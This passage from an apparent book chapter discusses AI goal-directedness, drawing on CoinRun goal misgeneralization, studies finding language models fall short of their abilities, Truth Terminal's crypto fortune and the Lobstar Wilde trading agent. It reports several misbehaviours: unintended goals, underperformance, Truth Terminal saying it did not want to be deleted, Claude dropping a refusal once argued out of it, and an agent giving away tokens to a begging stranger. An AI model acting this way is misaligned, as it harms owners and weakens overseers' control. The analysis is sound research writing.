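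A fixed trading rule fails for the same reason. The grandmother's computer, which kept a trust fund at 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds, at first seemed slightly goal-directed. Suppose a fault at the broker reverses its orders, so that an order to sell shares buys them. The fund holds 72,000 dollars in shares and 40,000 in bonds, so the computer orders a sale of 4,800 dollars' worth of shares. The fund ends up with 76,800 dollars in shares, nearly 69 per cent of its value. If prices stay the same, the next January the computer will order a sale of 9,600 dollars' worth and end up buying that much more. The grandmother would have rewritten the rule, but the computer keeps applying it.

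The CoinRun program probably fails too, at least once training is over. Kenton and colleagues point out that most programs trained by reinforcement learning would adopt a different policy only if someone retrained them. They therefore treat the training process as the agent, and generally not the finished program. This is uncomfortable because it is the finished program that runs past the coin.

The program trading the 1,000 dollars is harder to classify. Its network is also fixed, but each round's results go into the next prompt. If the broker reversed the program's orders, the next prompt would show that it owned more shares than before, and a capable model could stop trading or reverse its own orders to compensate. We might describe this as a new policy, or as the same policy responding to new input.

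### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's test into a numerical measure by comparing two ways of predicting what a system will do. One assumes that the system chooses at random, and the other assumes that it is pursuing a particular goal, perhaps imperfectly. The more accurate the second prediction is compared with the first, the more goal-directed the system is towards that goal.

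Suppose a trading program repeatedly chooses between two trades and picks the more profitable one 90 per cent of the time. If we assume it chooses at random, we give each trade a probability of 0.5, whose logarithm is ln 0.5 = −0.693. If we assume it pursues profit but sometimes makes mistakes, we can give the better trade a probability of 0.9. The average logarithm of the probabilities we gave to its choices is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. The difference is about 0.37 nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

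The measure's full name is maximum-entropy goal-directedness, where entropy means randomness. For each level of success at the goal, the method predicts the most random behaviour that would achieve that level, so the prediction assumes only the goal and how well the system pursues it. The method then uses the level that best predicts the system's actual behaviour.

A program that chose at random would score 0 nats, one that picked the better trade 80 per cent of the time would score 0.19, and one that always picked it would score 0.69. Scores add up over separate choices, so a program that was right 90 per cent of the time would score about 3.7 nats over ten choices. The score is the same whether we count the profit in dollars or cents. A system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect.

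Oddly, a program that always picked the worse trade would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a program a negative score instead. But the positive score makes some sense, because a program is unlikely to pick the worse trade every time by accident.

They also tested the measure in a small grid world, where a program had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, even a perfect program scored lower for reaching it, because more behaviors would have succeeded.

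The measure depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. Any program without randomness is perfectly predictable if its "goal" is to produce exactly the outputs it produces, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. The measure also cannot always separate means from ends. If a trader can affect its owner's wealth only through the account balance, it will score at least as high for the balance as for the wealth.

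In the original CoinRun levels, getting the coin and reaching the end require the same moves, so both goals predict the program's behavior about equally well. Their predictions differ only when someone moves the coin. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that testing a system under changed conditions might be the way to distinguish true goals from spurious ones. Combining a prediction score with an experiment of the kind that Kenton and colleagues propose is therefore more useful than using either alone.

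### How hard language models try

A program may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allowed, even if the result was poor. Suppose that stacking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and that a model measures well enough to build one of 17 centimetres but builds one of only 16.5. It gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random stacking, so its score is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

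The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic four tasks in a simulated world of blocks.

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Find such a division and build it, despite random changes to some actions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia |
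| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance |

Each model did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres high, and measurements were typically off by about a tenth of the height, but a model could take any number of them. To find out what each model could do, the researchers tested the component skills separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how well a model with those skills would do if it used them fully.

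Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers.

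Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its ability. The researchers found that long prompts explained only part of this shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something fairly stable about each model.

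The experiment measured only effort towards the goal in the prompt, so a low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block twenty times. If so, the models, like the CoinRun program, have an objective that only partly matches what their behaviour is organised to bring about. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Stacking five blocks is also a much shorter job than running a shop at a profit for months.

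*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent that coped with changes to its surroundings when the task stayed equally hard. It also coped when it had to do one thing as a means to another, which is where the program with the keys and chests went wrong. But irrelevant things that looked like goals affected its behaviour. This is a practical weakness in a program with money to spend, because anyone who wants to sell it something can try to distract it in the same way.

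### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Abel and colleagues doubt that any such test could settle the matter alone. They start from four conditions, taken largely from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and two co-authors. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that we can check each condition only after making a choice that the system itself does not determine. Together, these choices form a frame of reference.

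The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example of the boundary problem. When a person explores with a stick, we may count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. In CoinRun, we could draw the boundary around only the component that chose the moves, or also include the critic, which rated the wall most highly. With the trading program, we could draw it around only the language model, or also include the notes and the loop.

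The source of an action depends on which causes we include in our model, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own method. Goals are also hard to pin down, because any behaviour fits more than one goal. For example, if every outcome is worth zero, every behaviour is optimal. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count. A policy that responds differently to different inputs looks adaptive, but it is also a single rule that never changes. The trading program with the reversed orders raised the same difficulty.

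The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't make agency a matter of taste. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people who agree on the frame can measure the same speed. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which their examples don't establish. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might decide. If it does, some frames are better than others, because someone who insisted that the CoinRun program was pursuing the coin would keep making wrong predictions.

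The choice of frame can also depend on what we want to know. To predict what the trading program will buy tomorrow, we should include its notes, because they affect the purchase. To find out who should have prevented a bad purchase, we should include the developer and the woman who wrote the instruction.

### Whose purposes are they?

Someone could accept all of this and still hold that a machine has only the purposes people give it. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that AI systems are complex tools because their "intentions" are set from outside. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer or operator modifies it. Rehak also worries that calling AI systems agents diverts attention from the organisations that build and use them.

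CoinRun is awkward for this view, because nobody gave the program the goal of moving right. A defender could answer that running past the coin was just a malfunction, like a vending machine accepting a worthless metal disc. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a vending machine built to accept American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is the same size and weight. The machine works exactly as before, but because people now use it for a different purpose, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. Philosophers such as John Searle and Jerry Fodor held that artefacts like this have only derived intentionality, meaning that whatever they are about, or are for, comes from us, while human minds have original intentionality.

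The vending machine shows that people's purposes can determine what counts as a mistake, but they don't determine what a program's behaviour is organised to bring about. The researchers wanted the coin, so running past it was a failure by their standard. But the program failed systematically while still jumping and dodging skilfully, and we need the goal of moving right to predict where it would go. Rehak's concern about responsibility still applies, since the researchers chose both the training levels and the reward and are answerable for the result.

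### Learning as a source of goals

Fred Dretske, who accepted the distinction between original and derived intentionality, thought that learning could give a system the original kind. Butlin (2022) explains the idea in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Some state of the bird's visual system correlates with red pellets. The bird pecks at one, finds it palatable, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. The state now causes the pecking because it correlates with red pellets. According to Dretske, this is what makes behaviour an action controlled by thought.

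A thermostat also has an internal state that tracks the temperature and causes it to switch on the heating, but an engineer made that connection. Evolution made a similar one in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Neither the thermostat nor the plant learned anything, so on Dretske's account neither acts. He wrote to Dennett that people could make an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start.

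Fodor objected that Dretske's account needs a sharp line between the time when a creature is learning and the time when its inner states have a fixed meaning, and that any such line is arbitrary. Dennett raised the newly hatched cuckoo, which tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest before it could have learned to. It's hard to say how far the reason for this belongs to the chick, but Dretske has to say that it doesn't belong to the chick at all.

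Butlin makes a different complaint, that Dretske's conditions are too easy for software to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, produces the label "panda" because of an internal pattern that goes along with pictures of pandas, and it learned to do so because the two go together. It meets all of Dretske's conditions, but it isn't pursuing anything. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it could never learn to do one thing for the sake of another.

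Reinforcement learning can teach a program exactly that. In Q-learning, one common method, the program keeps an estimate *Q* of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best next action, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the old estimate for the action just taken, and γ makes later rewards count for a little less. Suppose a trading program pays 50 dollars for price data, so *R* is −50. Its old estimate for buying data was 0, the best trade it can now make has an estimated value of 100, and γ is 0.9. The result is −50 + 90 − 0 = 40, so the program raises its estimate for buying data, although the purchase itself lost money.

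Butlin concludes that an agent is a system that has learned to produce its outputs through a process sensitive to this kind of usefulness. The CoinRun program qualifies because it had to get through a whole level before it received any reward. It still qualifies after training ends because its moves still result from that learning. The definition from Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, generally implies that programs are not agents once their training is finished. Butlin also holds that systems become agents gradually as they learn, which somewhat weakens Fodor's demand for a sharp line.

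In 2022, Butlin judged that language models trained only to predict the next word were not agents, because their predictions during training did not affect the text that came next. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which a model's tool call changes what it reads next. Models trained this way seem to meet Butlin's condition. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) goes further, arguing that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment may be capable of acting for reasons.

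This account is weak because it relies on training history. Suppose someone trains a second network to copy a reinforcement learner's moves until the two behave identically. Butlin accepts that the copy would not be an agent, because its training did not depend on what the moves achieved. But if both networks traded shares, the woman with the 1,000 dollars would have no reason to treat them differently. Training history also points to the wrong goal in CoinRun. Training preserved the program's habits because they led to the coin, so on this account the program's goal is the coin, which it keeps missing. That is a legitimate use of the word "goal", but we can't use it to predict which way the figure will run.

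### Evolution and upbringing

People did not choose all their purposes either. Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and must hibernate in a capsule until 2401. She builds a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. Because she will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans, and another robot might talk it into abandoning her. Richard Dawkins described human beings in the same way, as survival machines that natural selection built for their genes. Anyone who says the robot's purposes are only hers because they came from her would therefore have to say that our purposes are borrowed too.

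Langosco and colleagues compare their results with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. Upbringing can work in a similar way. A girl may start playing the piano because her parents praise her for it, and still be playing at forty, long after they have stopped listening. By then we would say that playing is her own purpose.

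Dennett acknowledges that the comparison with evolution fails at one point. Natural selection has no foresight and genes want nothing, so we couldn't have borrowed our purposes from anybody, whereas the woman who owns the 1,000 dollars does want more money. But this difference is about where a purpose came from, and it doesn't show that the robot or the trading program isn't pursuing anything.

The comparison with upbringing fails because the girl had wants before she saw a piano and had some control over how she was shaped. She could refuse to practise and, as she grew up, ask herself whether she really liked playing. The CoinRun network began with no goals, and its trainers could replace the one it learned by changing a few levels and retraining it. On Barandiaran's account, the network would also lack the need to keep itself in existence.

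The CoinRun program has a goal in the sense that matters for predicting what it does, and it's a goal its makers neither shared nor intended it to have. This is better evidence of minimal agency than owning any amount of money, although the definition from Kenton and colleagues would still exclude the finished program. Like the sheepdog, the program can also be a tool. But the woman on holiday can't find out what her trading program is pursuing just by rereading her instruction. She would have to change the conditions, as the researchers did when they moved the coin, and watch what the program does.

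## Truth Terminal: a chatbot that said what it wanted and became rich

Unlike the CoinRun program, a language model can write a list of its wants when asked. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, set out to act on such a list from Truth Terminal, a chatbot he had put on the social network X. Within months, strangers had sent the chatbot cryptocurrency worth millions of dollars. Whether it wanted any of this depends on whether a language model can have desires at all, and on how much of what happened was Ayrey's doing.

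### From a mock religion to a fortune

In March 2024, Ayrey set two copies of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, talking to each other without end, and published the results on a website called Infinite Backrooms. One copy simulated a computer, and Ayrey steered the other towards talking about consciousness. In one conversation, the two copies invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene picture that people used to post on internet forums as a prank. Ayrey then wrote a paper about the religion with help from another copy of Claude.

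Next he fine-tuned Llama 70B, a freely available language model from Meta, by training it further on texts he chose. Accounts of those texts differ. According to *Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they were about 500 of the strangest conversations from the website, plus the paper. Ayrey told the online magazine Pirate Wires that he had wanted to make a copy of himself from his own chats with Claude. He said a coding mistake filled the training data with the times Claude had refused to go along with something he wrote, and the copy came out crude, funny and attention-seeking. If that is right, Truth Terminal, like the CoinRun program, learned something nobody intended.

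The chatbot began posting on 17 June 2024. The model wrote a command containing the text of each post, and a surrounding program sent the text to X. For about three weeks it posted general musings and jokes. On 8 July, three hours after a user asked it about "deep shitposts", it mentioned goatse for the first time, and from then on it described its purpose as promoting the "Goatse Singularity".

Ayrey also published what the chatbot had told him it would do with 5 million dollars. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, saw this and asked the chatbot whether it would accept a grant. According to Ettinger in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion...*, the chatbot asked for a better processor, 10,000 to 15,000 dollars for further training, 20,000 to 30,000 for "financial security", and a little for its creator. Andreessen sent about 0.87 bitcoin, then worth just over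 50,000 dollars.

On the evening of 10 October, the chatbot posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus. An hour later, a user showed it a new cryptocurrency of almost the same name, GOAT. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, attribute the token to an anonymous developer. Ayrey asked the chatbot whether it endorsed GOAT, and twelve minutes later it replied that it did. The price rose sharply. Speculators began sending other tokens to the chatbot's wallet, hoping it would mention them too, and within a week the wallet held just under $500,000 worth of them.

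GOAT's total market value peaked at 1.3 billion dollars. That figure is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so it is neither what the chatbot had nor what the holders could have raised by selling together. The chatbot's own wealth came mostly from gifts. As a sceptic quoted by Ettinger pointed out at the time, it had not multiplied Andreessen's 50,000 dollars by trading.

### Who approved the posts, held the keys and owned the money

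In October 2024, the crypto news site ChainCatcher relayed a statement from Ayrey that Truth Terminal had written all its posts and that he had put no information into its prompts. He had the log-ins for the X account but said he had never posted from it and had deleted only two posts. But he told Pirate Wires that there were things he did not let the chatbot post. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with Agnew, he described choosing among branches of the model's output and following the ones that led somewhere new. These statements are compatible if the model wrote the words and Ayrey had some say in which of them anyone saw. He doesn't seem to have approved every post in advance, but he could have stopped any of them.

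| Period | Posts | Keys to the money | Owner in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Written by the model; Ayrey could withhold or delete them | No money yet | Nobody |
| July to October 2024, after the grant | As before | Ayrey | Most likely Ayrey |
| October 2024 to January 2025, after GOAT | As before; at some point Ayrey added a filter to reduce its dealings with crypto traders | Ayrey | Most likely Ayrey, who had promised to hand the assets to a trust or similar body |
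| From January 2025 | As before | People acting for a foundation | The foundation, for whatever Ayrey had transferred to it |

The entries in the last column are partly inference. The bitcoin went to a wallet that Ayrey controlled, and the chatbot could not own it because a program is not a legal person. Ayrey called the wallet Truth Terminal's and said he managed it. He also held 1.25 million GOAT that other people had given him, and he promised not to trade it because he knew too much about how the chatbot worked. A court might have found that he held the grant on some condition, but in practice a donor who sends money "to an AI" gives it to whoever has the wallet's key.

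ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that in January 2025 a new foundation took over managing the wallet and the project's intellectual property, with the stated aim of helping Truth Terminal achieve its objectives. Ayrey called the foundation a short-term solution on the way to making the chatbot an autonomous entity. The foundation is legally the party to any contract made under this arrangement, though Pirate Wires describes it as letting the chatbot enter into contracts "with the help of human custodians". The arrangement resembles a peculium, the fund that an enslaved person managed under Roman law, but unlike the enslaved person, Truth Terminal cannot spend the fund itself.

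### Reading desires off behaviour

Ayrey's project makes most sense under interpretationism, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett developed in different versions. On this theory, to have a desire is to behave in ways that the best overall interpretation explains by that desire, and there is no further fact about whether the desire is really there. Dennett's intentional stance, which served as a test for goals in CoinRun, is a version of this theory.

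The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have used interpretationism to argue that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reach a similar conclusion by starting from what language models plainly do, such as answering a question about the boiling point of water. They argue that answering correctly and reliably takes knowledge, and that knowing something involves believing it. If a critic objects that the model lacks a body or a childhood, they ask why belief should require one.

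Cappelen and Dever also contrast language models with ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that turned people's statements back into questions. People who use ELIZA soon stop feeling that they are talking to someone, but the feeling survives long conversations with a language model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that models often become less accurate as conversations get longer. They add that a more convincing performance may simply produce a stronger illusion. They call the illusion linguistic pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

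Truth Terminal is a hard case for anyone who takes a chatbot's words at face value, because its claims about itself contradict one another. In posts that a third party collected in a dataset called *ct agents*, it called itself a "primordial goatse god", Andy Ayrey, and an imitation trained to write like him. Another post described a dream of being a machine learning model and ended with thanks for being human. It has also claimed to be sentient and to be a forest.

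An interpretationist doesn't have to say that Truth Terminal believed it was a god. When a comedian announces on stage that he is the Pope, we don't conclude that he believes it, because someone who believed it would do many things that the comedian never does. Assuming that Truth Terminal believed it was a god likewise barely helps us predict its next post, in which it might claim to be a forest. We can predict its posts much better if we assume that it wanted to spread its religion and entertain its followers. That would explain why it kept up the religious theme for months, and its claims to be a god would make sense as jokes or sermons.

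On this reading the chatbot had at least one desire, but not the ones Ayrey could spend money on. It had listed planting forests among its goals, along with fart jokes and strange films. A person who wants to plant a forest saves up, looks at land, and turns down a holiday that would use up the money. The chatbot could only post, so its followers could not tell whether its wish for a forest affected anything except what it wrote about forests. It also talked of buying its own data centre but repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, so anyone trying to carry out its wants would have had to decide which statements to take seriously.

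Ayrey chose which outputs to post, which makes them even harder to interpret. Suppose the model writes four drafts for each post, a quarter of all its drafts are about the religion, and a human editor picks a religious one whenever there is one. The chance that at least one of the four is religious is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent, so about two-thirds of the posts would be about the religion even though only a quarter of the drafts were. Nobody outside the project knows how strongly Ayrey selected, or for what. But the model and Ayrey together produced the behaviour the public saw, and his taste may explain part of the apparent obsession.

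### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, has long suggested that such posts can also be read as the model playing a part. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) describes the model as taking on a part, such as a helpful assistant or a god, and refining it as the dialogue goes on.

Their evidence includes a long conversation in which Shanahan asked Claude 3 Opus to act as the command line of an imaginary computer in "god mode". One of Ayrey's two copies of Claude had also simulated a computer. Shanahan told the imaginary machine to run a program called "create_mindfire", and Claude wrote that a god-like intelligence was now illuminating the cosmos. Shanahan had misspelt the file's name, so a real computer would have reported that no such file existed. Claude instead continued the story, writing what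 a computer in it would display.

This easily explains the chatbot's conflicting claims about itself, since an actor who plays Hamlet on Monday and Macbeth on Tuesday hasn't contradicted himself. It also helps make sense of what the chatbot wrote when Ayrey first switched it on, which upset him. It said that it didn't want to be deleted and felt sad that he turned it off when he had finished playing with it. Shanahan and Singler point out that the chatbots of early 2024 did no computing between one turn of a conversation and the next. Whatever those words expressed, the chatbot can't have been sad during the hours between turns.

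Shanahan and his co-authors don't claim to have settled whether models have minds, and their role-play account leaves room for desires. An actor playing a poisoner only stirs sugar into the wine, but a language model playing one with a tool for ordering chemicals may place the same order it would place if it wanted somebody dead. To predict what such a system will do, we need to know what the character wants. An interpretationist could therefore accept Shanahan's account of how the model produces text and still hold that the character's desires count as desires.

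The comparison with actors is also weaker for Truth Terminal than for Claude. An actor has a life and wants outside the play. Claude usually appears as a polite assistant, and Shanahan had to coax it into being a god. Ayrey built his character into the network by fine-tuning, so it appeared without coaxing. If a model shows the same purpose in every conversation, it's less clear that there is a separate actor behind the role. Truth Terminal's stated purpose was fairly stable after 8 July, while its identity changed from post to post, so the purpose is more likely to be something beyond a role. However, its prompt may have included its earlier posts, in which case it was partly continuing its own text.

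### Borrowed meaning and random words

A more radical objection is that neither the model nor the character means anything by its words. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet 2026) bases this objection on the difference between original and derived intentionality, discussed earlier with Dennett's vending machine. A thermometer that shows 22 degrees seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, whereas a person who looks into the yard and wrongly thinks there is a dog there has made a mistake, because the thought meant something to her.

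Keshet's argument runs in four steps.

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Such commitment requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to treat its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, have neither the meaningful states nor the ability, so they are not morally responsible for anything.

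A woman who posts that she is a god may be joking, lying or deluded, depending on what she believes. If Keshet is right, the chatbot was doing none of these, because it had no beliefs. Its sentence was still false, and readers of English still understood it. Keshet's example is a model that insists on keeping promises in one conversation and defends breaking them in another, without noticing the conflict or regarding either answer as binding.

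The title of the paper refers to the way a model picks its words. At each step the network gives every possible next word a probability, and the program then draws one at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is. If *p* is a word's original probability, its adjusted probability is

*p*^(1/*T*) ÷ (the sum of *p*^(1/*T*) over all the words).

Suppose that after "I am a" the network gives "god" a probability of 50 per cent, "forest" 30 and "human" 20. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. Raising it to 2 evens them out to about 42, 32 and 26 per cent, and lowering it to 0.5 widens the gaps, giving about 66, 24 and 11. According to the reconstruction on LessWrong, Ayrey ran the Claude conversations at a high temperature, which helped to make them so strange. Whether a post contains "god" or "forest" may therefore depend on a random number. Keshet concludes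 that nobody chose the word, because randomness makes an output unpredictable but does not make it anyone's own.

That is true of the random draw, but the draw is only the last step. A person who can't decide between two restaurants and tosses a coin has still chosen to eat out. If we set the temperature to zero, the program always takes the most likely word and the randomness disappears, but the question of whether the model chose remains open. The answer depends on how the network arrived at the probabilities.

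Keshet says the probabilities come from statistical patterns in human writing, with no weighing of reasons. This describes Truth Terminal's fine-tuning fairly well, if that consisted of learning to continue transcripts. It describes newer models less well, because their reinforcement learning depends on the results of their own outputs. Butlin thinks this is the difference that matters for agency.

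Shanahan's conversation also contains an awkward example for Keshet. Claude refused to go on, partly because it was concerned about the effect on people it would talk to later. Shanahan answered that this instance would cease to exist when the conversation ended, so there would be no later effects, and Claude continued. It dropped an objection when Shanahan removed the reason for it, which is roughly what we expect of something that responds to reasons. Keshet can reply that a system trained on many human arguments would produce this pattern without grasping any of them. But then no behaviour could count as evidence of grasping a reason, and we would need some other test.

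The paper offers two tests. One is grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for. A model trained only on text has processed the word "forest" alongside other words but has never encountered a forest. Keshet argues that models that also process images still rely mostly on text. The other test is whether the system's states are meaningful for the system itself. Functionalists, who think that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role, will ask what this second test adds. Keshet correctly answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't guarantee meaning. But functionalists usually care about the processes in between as well, and Keshet allows that intrinsic meaning could be physical. Keshet therefore needs to explain which physical process a transformer lacks, and pointing out that it calculates probabilities doesn't do that.

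Keshet's conclusion also concerns moral responsibility, which requires much more than having a desire. A cat can want to be let out, but nobody holds it responsible for commitments. The argument gives good grounds for not blaming Truth Terminal for the losses of people who bought GOAT at its peak price, but weaker grounds for denying that the chatbot wanted anything.

### Does an agent have to be conscious?

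Some philosophers think that something can be "meaningful for the system itself" only if the system is conscious. Himma thinks that agency requires mental states and that mental states require consciousness. John Searle argued for a version of the second claim. A man who has never heard of chemistry may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O. Since he might behave the same way with either desire, Searle thought that only how things seem to him, or could seem to him, determines which desire he has. On this view, an unconscious desire is one that could become conscious, and a system that is never conscious has no desires.

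A second argument starts from the fact that desires concern things that matter to someone. A thirsty person, for example, suffers until she drinks. If nothing feels good or bad to a system, it is hard to see why one outcome rather than another should count as the system getting what it wanted.

On the other side, people do a great deal without conscious thought. A driver can get home while thinking about dinner and remember none of the turns, yet each turn was something she did because she wanted to get home. Her desires and beliefs explain her route whether or not she was aware of them. Defenders of unconscious agency infer that a desire is whatever explains behaviour in this way. They can add that the man's wish for water and a wish for H₂O would also lead to different behaviour, for example if somebody offered him a bottle labelled "H₂O".

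The example of the driver doesn't establish as much as they need. She is conscious but not paying attention to the road, and she could turn her attention to it at any moment. Her case shows that a particular action need not be conscious, but it could still be true that only conscious beings act. The argument from explanation is better because it doesn't rely on her. The case for requiring consciousness is weaker still for minimal agency, since many accounts count even a bacterium as a minimal agent.

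Truth Terminal's claim to be sentient doesn't support either side. Conscious people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so a model will produce such claims whether or not they are true. Shanahan and Singler see little argument or evidence for taking them seriously. Truth Terminal had also said it was a forest, which is another reason to doubt what it says about itself. A model's denial is no better as evidence, because developers have trained some models to deny being conscious.

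Consciousness matters more to what Ayrey was trying to do. We can explain a chatbot's posts by a desire to spread a religion, in the interpretationist's sense, and still doubt that satisfying the desire would do anyone any good. If Truth Terminal has no experiences, and if moral status depends on sentience, then planting its forest would benefit birds and walkers but not the chatbot. When Ayrey talks of treating it with dignity, he assumes that its wants matter morally, and interpretationism alone doesn't establish that.

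### A human made the payments

In October 2024, Ettinger could not establish whether the chatbot had any contact with its wallet. Ayrey said that month that he was going to let it see how much it had and act on that. Three months later, according to ChainCatcher, Ayrey and a finance committee made the decisions about selling its Fartcoin, another token that its posts had inspired. They discussed how to manage the tokens without upsetting the market, and accepted an offer from an anonymous buyer who agreed not to resell in a way that would affect the price. They completed the deal on 21 January 2025. CryptoRank puts the quantity at 15 million tokens, which would have been worth nearly 22 million dollars at the market price two days later. Part of the proceeds was used to buy more GOAT.

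A sale that people carry out isn't necessarily theirs alone. A paralysed investor who tells her broker to sell half her shares has sold them, because the broker does what she says and would have kept the shares if she had said so. Ayrey had no such instruction. He and the committee used their own judgement about the buyer, the timing and the terms. The chatbot's posts may have influenced them, but so did the state of the market.

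Truth Terminal clearly influenced people. Ayrey told Agnew that its humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf, and when it briefly endorsed a token called Russell on 21 October 2024, the price rose by 30 per cent within hours. This kind of influence is a weak form of efficacy, because a catchy song can also make people spend money. The case for a stronger form would need evidence that the chatbot could bring about a particular result and adjust its posts when they failed to produce it. In July it had listed launching a cryptocurrency among its plans, and in October a stranger created one. Nothing suggests that the chatbot would have found another way if no stranger had done so.

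Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence while its objectives remain grounded in human design and use. Truth Terminal doesn't fit this description neatly, because Ayrey described its character as an accident and presented himself as serving its purposes. But it also served his purposes, as a research project and a source of GOAT, so it was still a tool in the relevant sense.

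Ayrey could have connected the wallet to the chatbot and let it pay for things itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, classes this as automation rather than autonomy. An agent with a wallet can pay without anyone's approval, but it is no more intelligent than before, and whoever runs the servers can still shut it down. Giving Truth Terminal the wallet's key would therefore not have given it new desires, though people could have tested some of its existing ones by watching whether it bought trees.

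## An AI trader that gave away its tokens by mistake

Truth Terminal never made a payment itself, but Lobstar Wilde, an AI trader that the engineer Nik Pash launched in February 2026, could pay anyone. Within three days, it had given a stranger tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Whether this was something the agent did or something that happened to it depends partly on what went wrong and partly on what counts as an action.

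### Fifty-two million tokens for a man who asked for 4 SOL

Pash, who worked at OpenAI, built the agent with OpenClaw, a framework for running a language model with tools and memory. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that he gave it an account on X, access to trading software, and a wallet with $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Accounts of the agent's objective differ. According to ForkLog (2026), Pash told it to turn the money into $1 million. His launch post, quoted in HODL FM (2026), adds that he told it to make no mistakes. But in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, recalled telling the agent to be itself and have fun, and said that money didn't interest it.

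Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR, gave the agent's wallet 5 per cent of the supply, and directed the trading fees there too. When someone on X begged for money, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send them the tokens, and post something mocking. On 22 February, a user called treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about 310 dollars, for treatment. The agent sent him all the LOBSTAR it had, some 52.4 million tokens.

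| Source of the figure | Value of the tokens |
|---|---|
| The agent's own post about the transfer | 250,000 dollars |
| SolanaFloor, for the time of the transfer | 441,000 dollars |
| Pash | 450,000 dollars |
| What treasure David got by selling them within about fifteen minutes | 40,000 dollars |
| SolanaFloor, after the price had recovered | Nearly 550,000 dollars |

All but one of these figures, like GOAT's 1.3 billion dollars, were calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by a market price. Treasure David's own sale pushed the price down, so he got less than a tenth of Pash's figure.

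### A lost memory or a misplaced decimal point

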